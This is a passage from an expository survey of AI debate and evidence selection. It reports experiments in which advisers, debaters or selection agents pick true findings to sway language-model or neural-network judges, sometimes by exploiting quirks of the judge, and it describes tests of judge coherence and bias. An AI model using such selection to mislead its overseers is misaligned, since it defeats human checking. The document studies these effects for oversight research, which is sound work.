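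Only some results about rational judges also hold for judges who make mistakes. De Clippel and Zhang study a sender who commits to an inquiry in advance, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Their results cover any judge whose verdict is a fixed function of the verdict Bayes' rule would give from the same prior. This includes judges who underweight or overweight evidence or the prior, and judges who move only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian verdict.

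One can find the best inquiry for such a judge by first replacing each ideal verdict with the judge's distorted one, to see what the judge would do, and then solving the problem as if the judge were rational. The sender still never needs more possible results than there are states of the world, so two results are enough when the question is guilt or innocence.

In the prosecutor's case (a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5), a judge who halves every log-likelihood ratio convicts only when the evidence would raise an ideal judge's probability of guilt to at least 0.7. This lowers the highest possible conviction rate from 60% (0.3/0.5) to 43% (0.3/0.7).

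The averaging judge and the judge who treats repeated evidence as independent fall outside this class, because their verdicts depend on how the sender divides up the evidence. Suppose a judge hears one laboratory result in four different reports and counts it four times. The prosecutor now needs evidence that would take an ideal judge only to 0.35:

| Judge | Ideal verdict needed to convict | Highest conviction rate | Innocent people convicted, out of 70 |
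|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.50 | 60% | 30 |
| Halves every weight | 0.70 | 43% | 13 |
| Counts one result four times | 0.35 | 87% | 57 |

With more copies, the conviction rate approaches 100%. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Gilat Levy, Inés Moreno de Barreda and Ronny Razin that a sender facing this kind of judge can get close to its ideal outcome. The previous section's ceiling on persuasion, the prior divided by the threshold, therefore does not protect a judge who counts the same evidence repeatedly.

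The judge who halves every weight convicts fewer innocent people than the ideal judge because the prosecutor has to run a more accurate inquiry to get any convictions. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect in a model where a customer with a moderate bias against a firm's product can be better off than a rational one, because the firm must limit its recommendations to better matches. If the bias is too strong, no evidence can persuade the customer to buy. The benefit depends on the sender committing to an inquiry in advance. A debater who picks among existing findings cannot make them more accurate, and halving the weights in the six-finding example changed no decisions at a threshold of 1/2.

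If a conservative judge moves a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the correct verdict, a sender who only wants to win never does worse against a less conservative judge. This can fail if the sender also cares about the truth. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee gathers information for a manager who may give a project to him, to a colleague or to nobody. If the evidence is too encouraging, the manager will choose the colleague. When the manager is slightly conservative, the employee can reveal more of the truth without losing the project, so he does better. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extends the analysis to a sender who sees the result of one inquiry before choosing a second. By then the sender and the judge hold different beliefs, even if they began with the same prior, but the problem can still be converted to one with a shared prior and solved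 in the same way.

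## Measuring how far selected evidence moves a machine judge

A machine judge has no published Bayesian network from which to compute its reachable range, but an experimenter can measure the range directly. The same judge can hear one case thousands of times, with different findings each time and no memory of the earlier hearings. The recipe is:

1. Fix the judge (the same model with the same instructions and settings) and a list of true findings for each case.
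2. Fix the number of findings the judge sees.
3. Vary who selects them: chance, a single adviser who wants to win, two opponents, or the best possible selector, who tries to bring the judge to the right answer.
4. Record how often the judge is right, and how far the verdict moves from the verdict before the hearing and from the full-evidence verdict.

The baseline is the judge's verdicts on randomly selected evidence. If the amount of evidence stays the same, any difference from that baseline comes from selection. The best possible selector shows how much selection could help the judge, and an adviser who argues for a wrong answer shows how much it could hurt.

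Language models also respond to the order of the evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that when pieces of evidence conflict, those later in the prompt tend to influence the answer more. An experimenter should therefore show each selection in more than one order.

### Digits, pixel by pixel

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018, using images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the digit and the judge did not. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all. They could reveal only pixels in the pen stroke. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from randomly selected stroke pixels. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal by simulating thousands of continuations of the game.

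| Pixels shown | Judge right, random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie can change | Honest debater wins, lie fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The true digit has to score higher than all nine others on the same few pixels if the pixels are random or if the liar can switch to any wrong digit during the game. If the liar has to name one wrong digit at the start, the honest debater can pick pixels that count against that digit. Irving and colleagues still counted an image as lost if any of the nine possible lies would have won. With four pixels, more than two thirds of the improvement over random pixels came from making the liar commit to one digit.

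Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could show only white stroke pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

The experiment had no condition with a single adviser, so it could not show whether having an opponent made the difference. The judge had also learned only from randomly chosen pixels, so selection neglect was built in.

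### One adviser against two opponents

A 2026 version of the experiment added a single adviser and the best possible selector, and varied the selectors' strength. It used three standard sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs), each with ten classes. It also used a "whitened" version of each set, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so that only subtler patterns distinguish the classes. A grid split each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. A cell cannot be false and has no wording, so these experiments isolate the effect of selection better than any experiment with text.

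| Images | Network that sees the whole image | Judge, four random cells | Judge, best possible four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2% | 60.6% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 66.7% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 96.8% |
| Photographs | 70.9% | 39.3% | 70.2% |
| Photographs, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 67.4% |

The best possible selector did not know the true class. It took the answer of a separate network that saw the whole image, then showed the judge the four cells that made the judge most confident in that answer. This made the judge almost as accurate as the other network. But different cells could often make this judge just as confident in a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that the four cells would have convinced an ideal judge.

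The single adviser was free to argue for any class. At full strength, it searched all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and committed to the class and set that got the highest probability from the judge. Training an adviser to get high probabilities from this judge would push it towards the same behaviour. Weaker advisers ranked the sets by how well they supported each class. They committed to the class whose top-ranked sets had the highest average support, and showed one of those sets at random. For the weakest adviser, the average covered every set, so it didn't select evidence, and its answer was the class the judge favoured on average over all possible sets.

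In the debates, one debater committed to a class and the opponent showed cells that lowered the judge's probability for it. At full strength, both debaters played perfectly by working backwards through every possible sequence of cells, as in a feature debate. The next table shows how often the adviser, or in the debates the committed debater, was right.

| Images | Weakest adviser | Strongest adviser | Strongest opponents, four turns |
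|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The adviser's answers became less accurate on all six sets as its selection grew stronger. The fall was smallest on ordinary digits (3.1 percentage points) and largest on whitened digits (22.8). On whitened clothing, the strongest adviser was wrong on 49% of the images. For each of those images, some choice of four cells gave a wrong answer a higher probability than any four cells gave the right answer. Debate's accuracy stayed almost flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the weakest adviser's.

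The judge's accuracy followed a different pattern. With the strongest adviser, the judge always favoured the class the adviser had committed to, so the two were right equally often. On ordinary digits, they were right 90.4% of the time, while the judge was right 60.6% of the time with random cells. The judge was more accurate with the adviser's cells than with random ones on every set except whitened clothing, even though the adviser chose cells only to make the judge confident. The judge was often more accurate still with a moderately strong adviser. On whitened digits, its accuracy peaked at 79.5% and then fell to 72.0% as the adviser got better at finding cells that fooled the judge.

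By this measure, having an opponent didn't help much. When the experimenters compared the methods at their best strengths, the judge was more accurate with the single adviser on four of the six sets, and debate's largest lead was 1.2 points. A debate has only four cells, and two of them come from the opponent, who is trying to lower the judge's confidence, which is a serious handicap.

The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly keeps the adviser away from the rare combinations of cells on which the judge goes badly wrong. Debate did little more than that, beating the weakest adviser by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the sets. Averaging the judge's opinion over random hearings therefore worked nearly as well as debate. The experimenters warn that this may hold only for images, where random evidence is usually informative. Random lines from a book, for example,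 would rarely answer a question about it.

### Training the judge on selected evidence

The judge in all these comparisons was frozen, meaning that it had learned from random cells and did not adapt to the selectors. The experimenters also trained judges on the cells that selectors chose. At each step, the selectors searched for their best play against the current judge, and training then adjusted the judge towards the right answer for the cells it had seen. A judge trained this way can become selection-aware without anyone writing down a selection rule. In the main version, the judge also saw which class the adviser or debater had committed to.

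| Judge and selector | Right answers, digits | Right answers, whitened clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge, strongest adviser | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Frozen judge, strongest opponents, two turns | 95.3% | 73.3% |
| Trained judge, adviser | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Trained judge, opponents, two turns | 93.4% | 75.4% |

With a trained judge, debate's advantage disappeared. Part of the adviser's improvement may come from a weaker search, since the adviser tried only 1,296 sets of cells per image in these runs, about 2% of the total. But on whitened clothing, no adviser of any strength exceeded 72.5% with the frozen judge, so the weaker search probably does not explain the whole rise to 75.5%. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates (88.9% on digits and 65.5% on whitened clothing), and the experimenters found no clear explanation.

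To test whether the judges used the structure of the debate, the experimenters trained control judges who saw the selected cells in scrambled order and weren't told which debater had chosen each one. When the committed class was visible, the control judges did about as well as the original judges. The judges had mostly learned to believe the debater's claim and to doubt it when the cells contradicted it, which was enough to keep most claims honest.

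Knowing who chose each cell did help the judge when the experimenters hid the committed class. On digits with two turns, accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 87.0% for the controls. With four turns, it was 85.2%, compared with 73.7%. But the judge may only have used the information to work out which digit the first debater was supporting.

Under one scoring rule, the opponent also committed to a class and could choose the same one as the first debater. When the two agreed, as they often did, neither had a reason to show informative cells. On digits, judges who could not see the claims were right only about 58% of the time, although the first debater's answer was right 89% to 94% of the time. Sornwanee's model has the same weakness.

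In another test, the debaters could attach one bit of free comment to each cell, the simplest possible form of argument. They mostly used the bits to repeat their claim, and the judge's accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Richer arguments might have a larger effect, especially on questions where the judge has the evidence but lacks the time or ability to work through it.

Training a judge like this requires training cases with known answers. The training would help on questions that nobody can answer only if the judge's habits carried over to those questions.

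### Choosing sentences from a passage

Text gives an experimenter less control, because a debater who writes freely can also misstate, exaggerate and distract. Restricting debaters to quotation mostly prevents this. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used this restriction with reading-comprehension exams. For each possible answer, a software agent picked the sentence from the passage that most raised the judge's probability for that answer. The main judges were versions of BERT, an early language model.

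One passage had three possible answers, and for each answer an agent found a single sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer. With a disclosure budget of one sentence, the reachable range for every answer therefore ran from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Perez and colleagues also showed the sentences to people. Those who read one sentence from the most successful agent chose that agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. With no sentence, the figures were 52.5% and 15.8%. A single true sentence roughly doubled the chance that a person would accept a particular wrong answer, but right answers were still much easier to support.

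Some agents searched for sentences by querying the judge directly, and others had learned to predict what would convince it. Direct search was especially good at convincing the judge it had queried, but worse at convincing people (38.4% chose the agent's answer, against 42.0% for the best learned agent). Perez and colleagues suspect that direct search sometimes found sentences that exploited a quirk of the judge model. An experimenter can check for this by showing the same selection to other judges. If it sways only the original judge, the selector has probably found a flaw in that judge rather than strong evidence.

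When agents for all the answers competed, their pooled sentences helped a judge that did poorly with the full text. A judge trained on short passages answered 44.1% of questions about long passages correctly when it read them in full, 44.7% when it read random sentences, and up to 50.2% when it read the competing agents' sentences. On short passages, which the judge could handle, the agents' sentences gave no real improvement over the full text (at most 57.7%, against 57.4%), though random sentences did much worse (49.2%). The gain on long passages therefore depended on the judge's difficulty with reading them in full.

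Later experiments let language models argue as well as quote, while hiding the passage from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), each debate had a second version in which the debaters swapped answers, so a judge would gain nothing by preferring one debater's position. Debate can beat consultancy in such settings, but its advantage shrinks if the judge can read the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

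*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes a way to measure how persuasive each finding is. The experimenters gave a model two paragraphs at a time, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the percentage of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. A debater could choose findings by ranking them by win rate, but the ranking would miss findings like the earthquake in the burglary example.

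### Misleading truths compared with falsehoods

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared a true but misleading statement with a false one that supports the same wrong answer. One question is about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The true statement gives the wage a year later, and the false one gives that same figure for 2015. They tested six open models on 959 multiple-choice questions. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly on its own. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong answer.

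| What the model saw | Misleading truth | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| The statement and the correct fact | 0.9% | 21.0% |

An ideal judge who already knew the 2015 wage would not change the answer because of the 2016 figure, so the 29.3% is a failure by the judge. In a separate task, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether the misleading truth applied to the question, and the models recognised that it did not in only 62.4% of cases. Even when they recognised this, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they saw the statement alone. An instruction to use only applicable information, and to abstain otherwise, roughly halved the errors from misleading truths, mostly because the models abstained far more often. With this instruction, they also gave fewer right answers when they had the correct fact.

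One decisive reply almost eliminated the effect of a misleading truth, which is encouraging for debate. It worked less well against falsehoods, especially when the falsehood came first (38.1% still switched, against 3.9% when the correct fact came first). But the reply stated the answer outright, and few disputes have a single finding that does so. The misleading truth and the falsehood also differ in more than their truth, because the misleading truth names the wrong year and the falsehood names the right one. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make fewer of these mistakes.

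Judges might do better with a verdict for claims that are true but selective, but the model judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used such a verdict too rarely. Their instructions offered "conflicting" for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression, told them not to treat such claims as simply refuted, and gave three worked examples.

In free-form debates, much of the harm comes from misrepresentation and overconfidence rather than selection. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had language models debate whether an AI's response contained a mistake. For four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching mistakes. The debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements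 or made overconfident claims, so the low scores are weak evidence of how far true evidence could have misled the judge. One of the paper's remedies, checking that quotations exactly match the source, catches invented quotations but not selective ones.

### A judge who chooses what to check

Fact-checking can become a kind of selection. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented worlds. Both had a page-long description of the world in question, and one of them, the dishonest debater, argued for a wrong answer. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller one. It could not read the description, but in some versions of the experiment it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with each figure based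 on 318 debates.

| Judge | No questions | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

A few checks made both judges less accurate. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main patterns. In the first, which accounted for about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker called it false. For example, the judge asked whether the description stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the checker answered no.

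In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge asked the checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checker confirmed the statement, and the judge gave this too much weight, treating it as support for the whole argument. No debater had to arrange this, because the judge chose which statement to check.

With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. That sample is too small to show an improvement, because we would expect less than one mistake in 39 debates at the judge's error rate without questions.

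The experiment shows less about how far selection alone can move a judge, because the debaters could misdescribe the world as well as select facts about it. The larger judge also got 98% of the debates right without seeing the description or asking any questions, so something in the arguments must have revealed the answer, perhaps because the honest case was more coherent.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

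Even when the judge has all the evidence, a debater can choose what to draw attention to. Elasky and colleagues studied this with problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics to their code and logic problems. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

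| Problems and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
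| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight comparisons as successes for debate, because in those five the full debate clearly beat the proposer's one-sided defence. After a reader objected that macro-F1 might favour judges who divide their verdicts evenly, they recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions. The same five gains remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 points.

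How much the debate appears to help depends on the baseline. In all three mathematics comparisons, the judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. For gpt-oss, the full debate only brought the judge back to how it would have done with no argument. On logic, and on code with the stronger Qwen pair, the judge did better after the debate than with the solution alone. Nearly all of that gain came from the critic's opening rather than the later exchanges.

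Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the comparisons where debate did not help, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Even the stronger judges relied heavily on the critic and did much worse when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. The critic could also agree with the proposer, so the setup was less adversarial than a debate between two opponents. The study mostly measures whether a judge can use a better model's skill, and it can't separate a well-chosen objection from a false one.

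Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study tested AI judges with the same kinds of debate and consultancy as its human judges. After a debate, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged 70.7%, about the same as the human judges. Qwen2.5-7B was 19 percentage points less accurate after consultancy. Giving GPT-4o personas that matched the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs raised its accuracy after debate to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona.

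A machine judge can be about as accurate as a human one and still be a poor substitute, because the two may make different errors. On the same debates, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree in 58% of cases even if their errors were unrelated, so the machine and human errors overlapped only partly. The debaters wrote their own arguments and no judge saw randomly chosen evidence, so the results don't separate the effect of selection from that of rhetoric.

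The quality of a model's rhetoric can depend on which side it has to argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models cited more evidence when they argued against their own beliefs, and the judge preferred those arguments in direct comparisons. Swapping the debaters' sides, as in the reading-comprehension debates, helps offset this difference.

Average accuracy can also hide large changes in belief. Carro and colleagues tested machine judges on the science and technology questions from their human study. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also gave each judge either a true or a false general belief about the topic beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy then barely changed in either format, but the results looked very different when they separated the judges by starting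 belief:

| Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more likely to follow its initial belief, whether true or false, while a single consultant made it less likely to do so. Averaging the results across both starting beliefs would have suggested that neither format had much effect. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief.

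## Finding a machine judge's errors without knowing the right answers

The accuracy figures in the previous section all depend on an answer key. Without one, an experimenter can still check whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other. Suppose a judge puts the probability that a bridge is safe at 0.6 and, in a separate session, puts the probability that it is unsafe at 0.6 as well. These can't both be right, because the two probabilities must sum to 1. An experimenter can use a coherence test to find contradictions of this kind, by checking whether the judge's probabilities together obey the rules of probability theory.

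Five such tests suit a debate judge. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

| Test | What a coherent judge does | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Gives a claim and its denial probabilities that add up to 1 | Two questions |
| Order | Gives the same verdict on the same findings in another order | Two hearings |
| Swap | Gives the same verdict when the debaters exchange positions or names | Two hearings |
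| Average | Has the same average belief before and after the evidence | Many cases, with two beliefs from each |
| Movement | Changes its belief only as much as its uncertainty falls | Many cases, with a belief after every finding |

A language model's output is partly random, so one contradictory pair of answers may be due to chance. The experimenter should ask the judge each version of a question several times and compare the average answers.

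### Claims and their denials

A judge who fails the denial test can lose money whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the judge gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.5, and so will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true and $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Someone can sell the judge both bets for $1.10 and will have to pay out exactly $1, so the judge loses $0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Beliefs are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the axioms of probability.

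*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it in an automated market. Probabilities of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its denial allow a profit of about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057. The second contradiction is much larger on the log-odds scale, because 0.89 for the claim means odds of about 8 to 1 that it is true, while 0.01 for the denial implies odds of 99 to 1.

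They ran ten checks on language models' answers to questions about future events. One check required the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability that both happen. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave probabilities for an event and its denial that were at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6 on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr had found similar contradictions in GPT-4 in 2023.

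Newer models still fail such tests when they can't see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B related forecasting questions in 30 scenarios. With each question in a separate chat, failure rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. With all the questions in one chat, Gemini failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. But a single chat makes the test easier, because a model that can see it gave an event a probability of 0.6 only has to subtract from 1 to get the probability that the event won't happen. Separate chats are therefore the fairer test of a judge that will decide each case on its own.

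The denial test is also a weak guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score once the outcomes were known. For the conditional check above, the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the denial test, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters with worse contradictions were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Part of any such correlation arises because better models tend to do better across tasks. A general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

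The experimenter can also compare the judge's stated probability with its decision. A model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds is inconsistent. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), such inconsistencies are substantially less common in the most capable models. In a debate, the experimenter can check whether the judge accepts exactly those claims whose stated probability is above the threshold for acceptance.

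### The same findings in another order

An ideal judge with selection neglect reaches the same verdict whatever order the findings come in, even if the findings depend on one another. A selection-aware judge may reasonably respond to the order if the debaters chose it, since a weak opening suggests a weak case. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the findings and tell the judge that the order is random.

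Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used the order test on an assistant that recommends flights. The assistant sees which of three flights a traveller chose in each of several rounds, then recommends one in the next round. One copy of the model Gemma 2 9B had been trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights the travellers actually wanted. The first copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, and shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either rate. A copy with neither kind of training stayed near the chance rate of one in three in both orders, so a judge that guesses can appear as little affected by order as one that reasons well. Comparing verdicts case by case is a stricter test, because these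 overall rates could stay the same even if shuffling changed many individual recommendations.

### Positions and length

In Kovařík and Carey's check, described earlier, the debaters argue the case again in the opposite order, so they may choose different findings. The swap test keeps the transcript fixed and swaps only the debaters' labels or the order of two statements, so any change in the verdict is the judge's error.

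Most of the evidence comes from judges comparing two written answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models judged 1,120 pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The verdicts on which answer was better were inconsistent between the two orders in 76.2% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

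A failure rate alone does not separate a systematic preference from random wavering. For that, the experimenter has to count how often each position won both times. *BayesJudge* (2026) has such counts for judges of text summaries:

| Judge | Pairs that failed the swap | Second position won both times | First position won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
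| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

Averaging the two orders removes Claude Haiku 4.5's bias toward the second position, but it turns those 794 verdicts into ties, since they contain no usable judgment about the pairs.

The direction of the preference can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer it saw *first* on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. When judges ranked five responses in another setting, each position won between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the unbiased 20% (*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, 2026). A model should therefore be tested in the debate format where it will judge, even if a figure for its bias has already been published. The test should include close cases, because *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026),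 a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the candidates are similar in quality.

Bias toward length is harder to test because a longer answer may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank eight answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. They cite an experiment in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions, which suggests that some judges reward length itself. The effect was mild in the five-response setting, where the longer response won 53.7% of comparisons. A debate designer can isolate the effect of length by having an argument rewritten at twice the length with no new findings.

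### Judges that prefer their own answers

Many debate experiments use one model as both debater and judge. Any preference the judge has for its own style helps neither side if both debaters are copies of it, but helps one side if the debaters are different models.

A judge that ranks its own answers highly may just write good answers. Ansari and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the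 other judges also ranked its answers highly, so the gap was only 0.97 places.

Hiding the authors' names made almost no difference to the gap. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown. A judge could pass a test that swaps the names while favouring its own style. Recognition may still play a part, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference for answers that the judge identified as its own.

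Other measurements of self-preference have turned out to reflect mostly the judge's uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and will then often vote for a bad one, whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much the votes changed. On one set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, 7.6 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. They also repeated four earlier lines of research, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some self-preference remained. On a set of open-ended requests, for example, Gemma 2 9B favored its own bad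 answers over other models' equally bad ones by 22.9 points.

Random ranking errors could also explain some of Ansari and colleagues' figures. Such errors pull answers towards the middle of the ranking, making bad answers look better and good ones look worse. They could account for the small gaps of the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last, but not for the gap of Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked first. The comparison also can't show which judge is right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

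### Average belief before and after

A rational judge's verdicts average out to the prior. To test whether a judge's verdicts do this, an experimenter records the judge's beliefs before and after the evidence in many cases and averages the changes.

The experimenter has to measure each change relative to the side the debater is on. In the earlier example of a debater who hides bad test results, the naive judge's average rises from 0.5 to 0.59. If half the debaters argue against the claim, the judge's average in their cases is 0.41. The average across all cases is then 0.5, the same as at the start, so it doesn't show the error.

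Errors can also cancel between cases that start from different beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, addressed this by fitting a line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + a constant

For a rational judge, *M* is zero. If *M* is 0.1, the judge's belief rises by 0.05 more on average in cases where it starts at 0.8 than in cases where it starts at 0.3, so the judge tends to move further towards what it already believed.

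He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasts, opinions that people posted online for others to challenge, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, and GPT-4o rated the belief they expressed at each step. With step-by-step reasoning, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions. Each figure is for a single step, so the drift can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the drift.

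In debate, none of the 18 values of *M* on forecasts differed significantly from zero, but all 18 on papers were positive, 11 of them significantly. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain the positive values, because if GPT-4o rated a starting belief too high by accident, its next rating would usually be lower, which pushes *M* below zero.

On forecasts, models whose *M* was further from zero, in either direction, tended to have worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, models with an *M* near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with an *M* of about 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues could not show the same link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

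A judge's beliefs can drift even without new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly answer the same multiple-choice question in one conversation. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

### Movement and uncertainty

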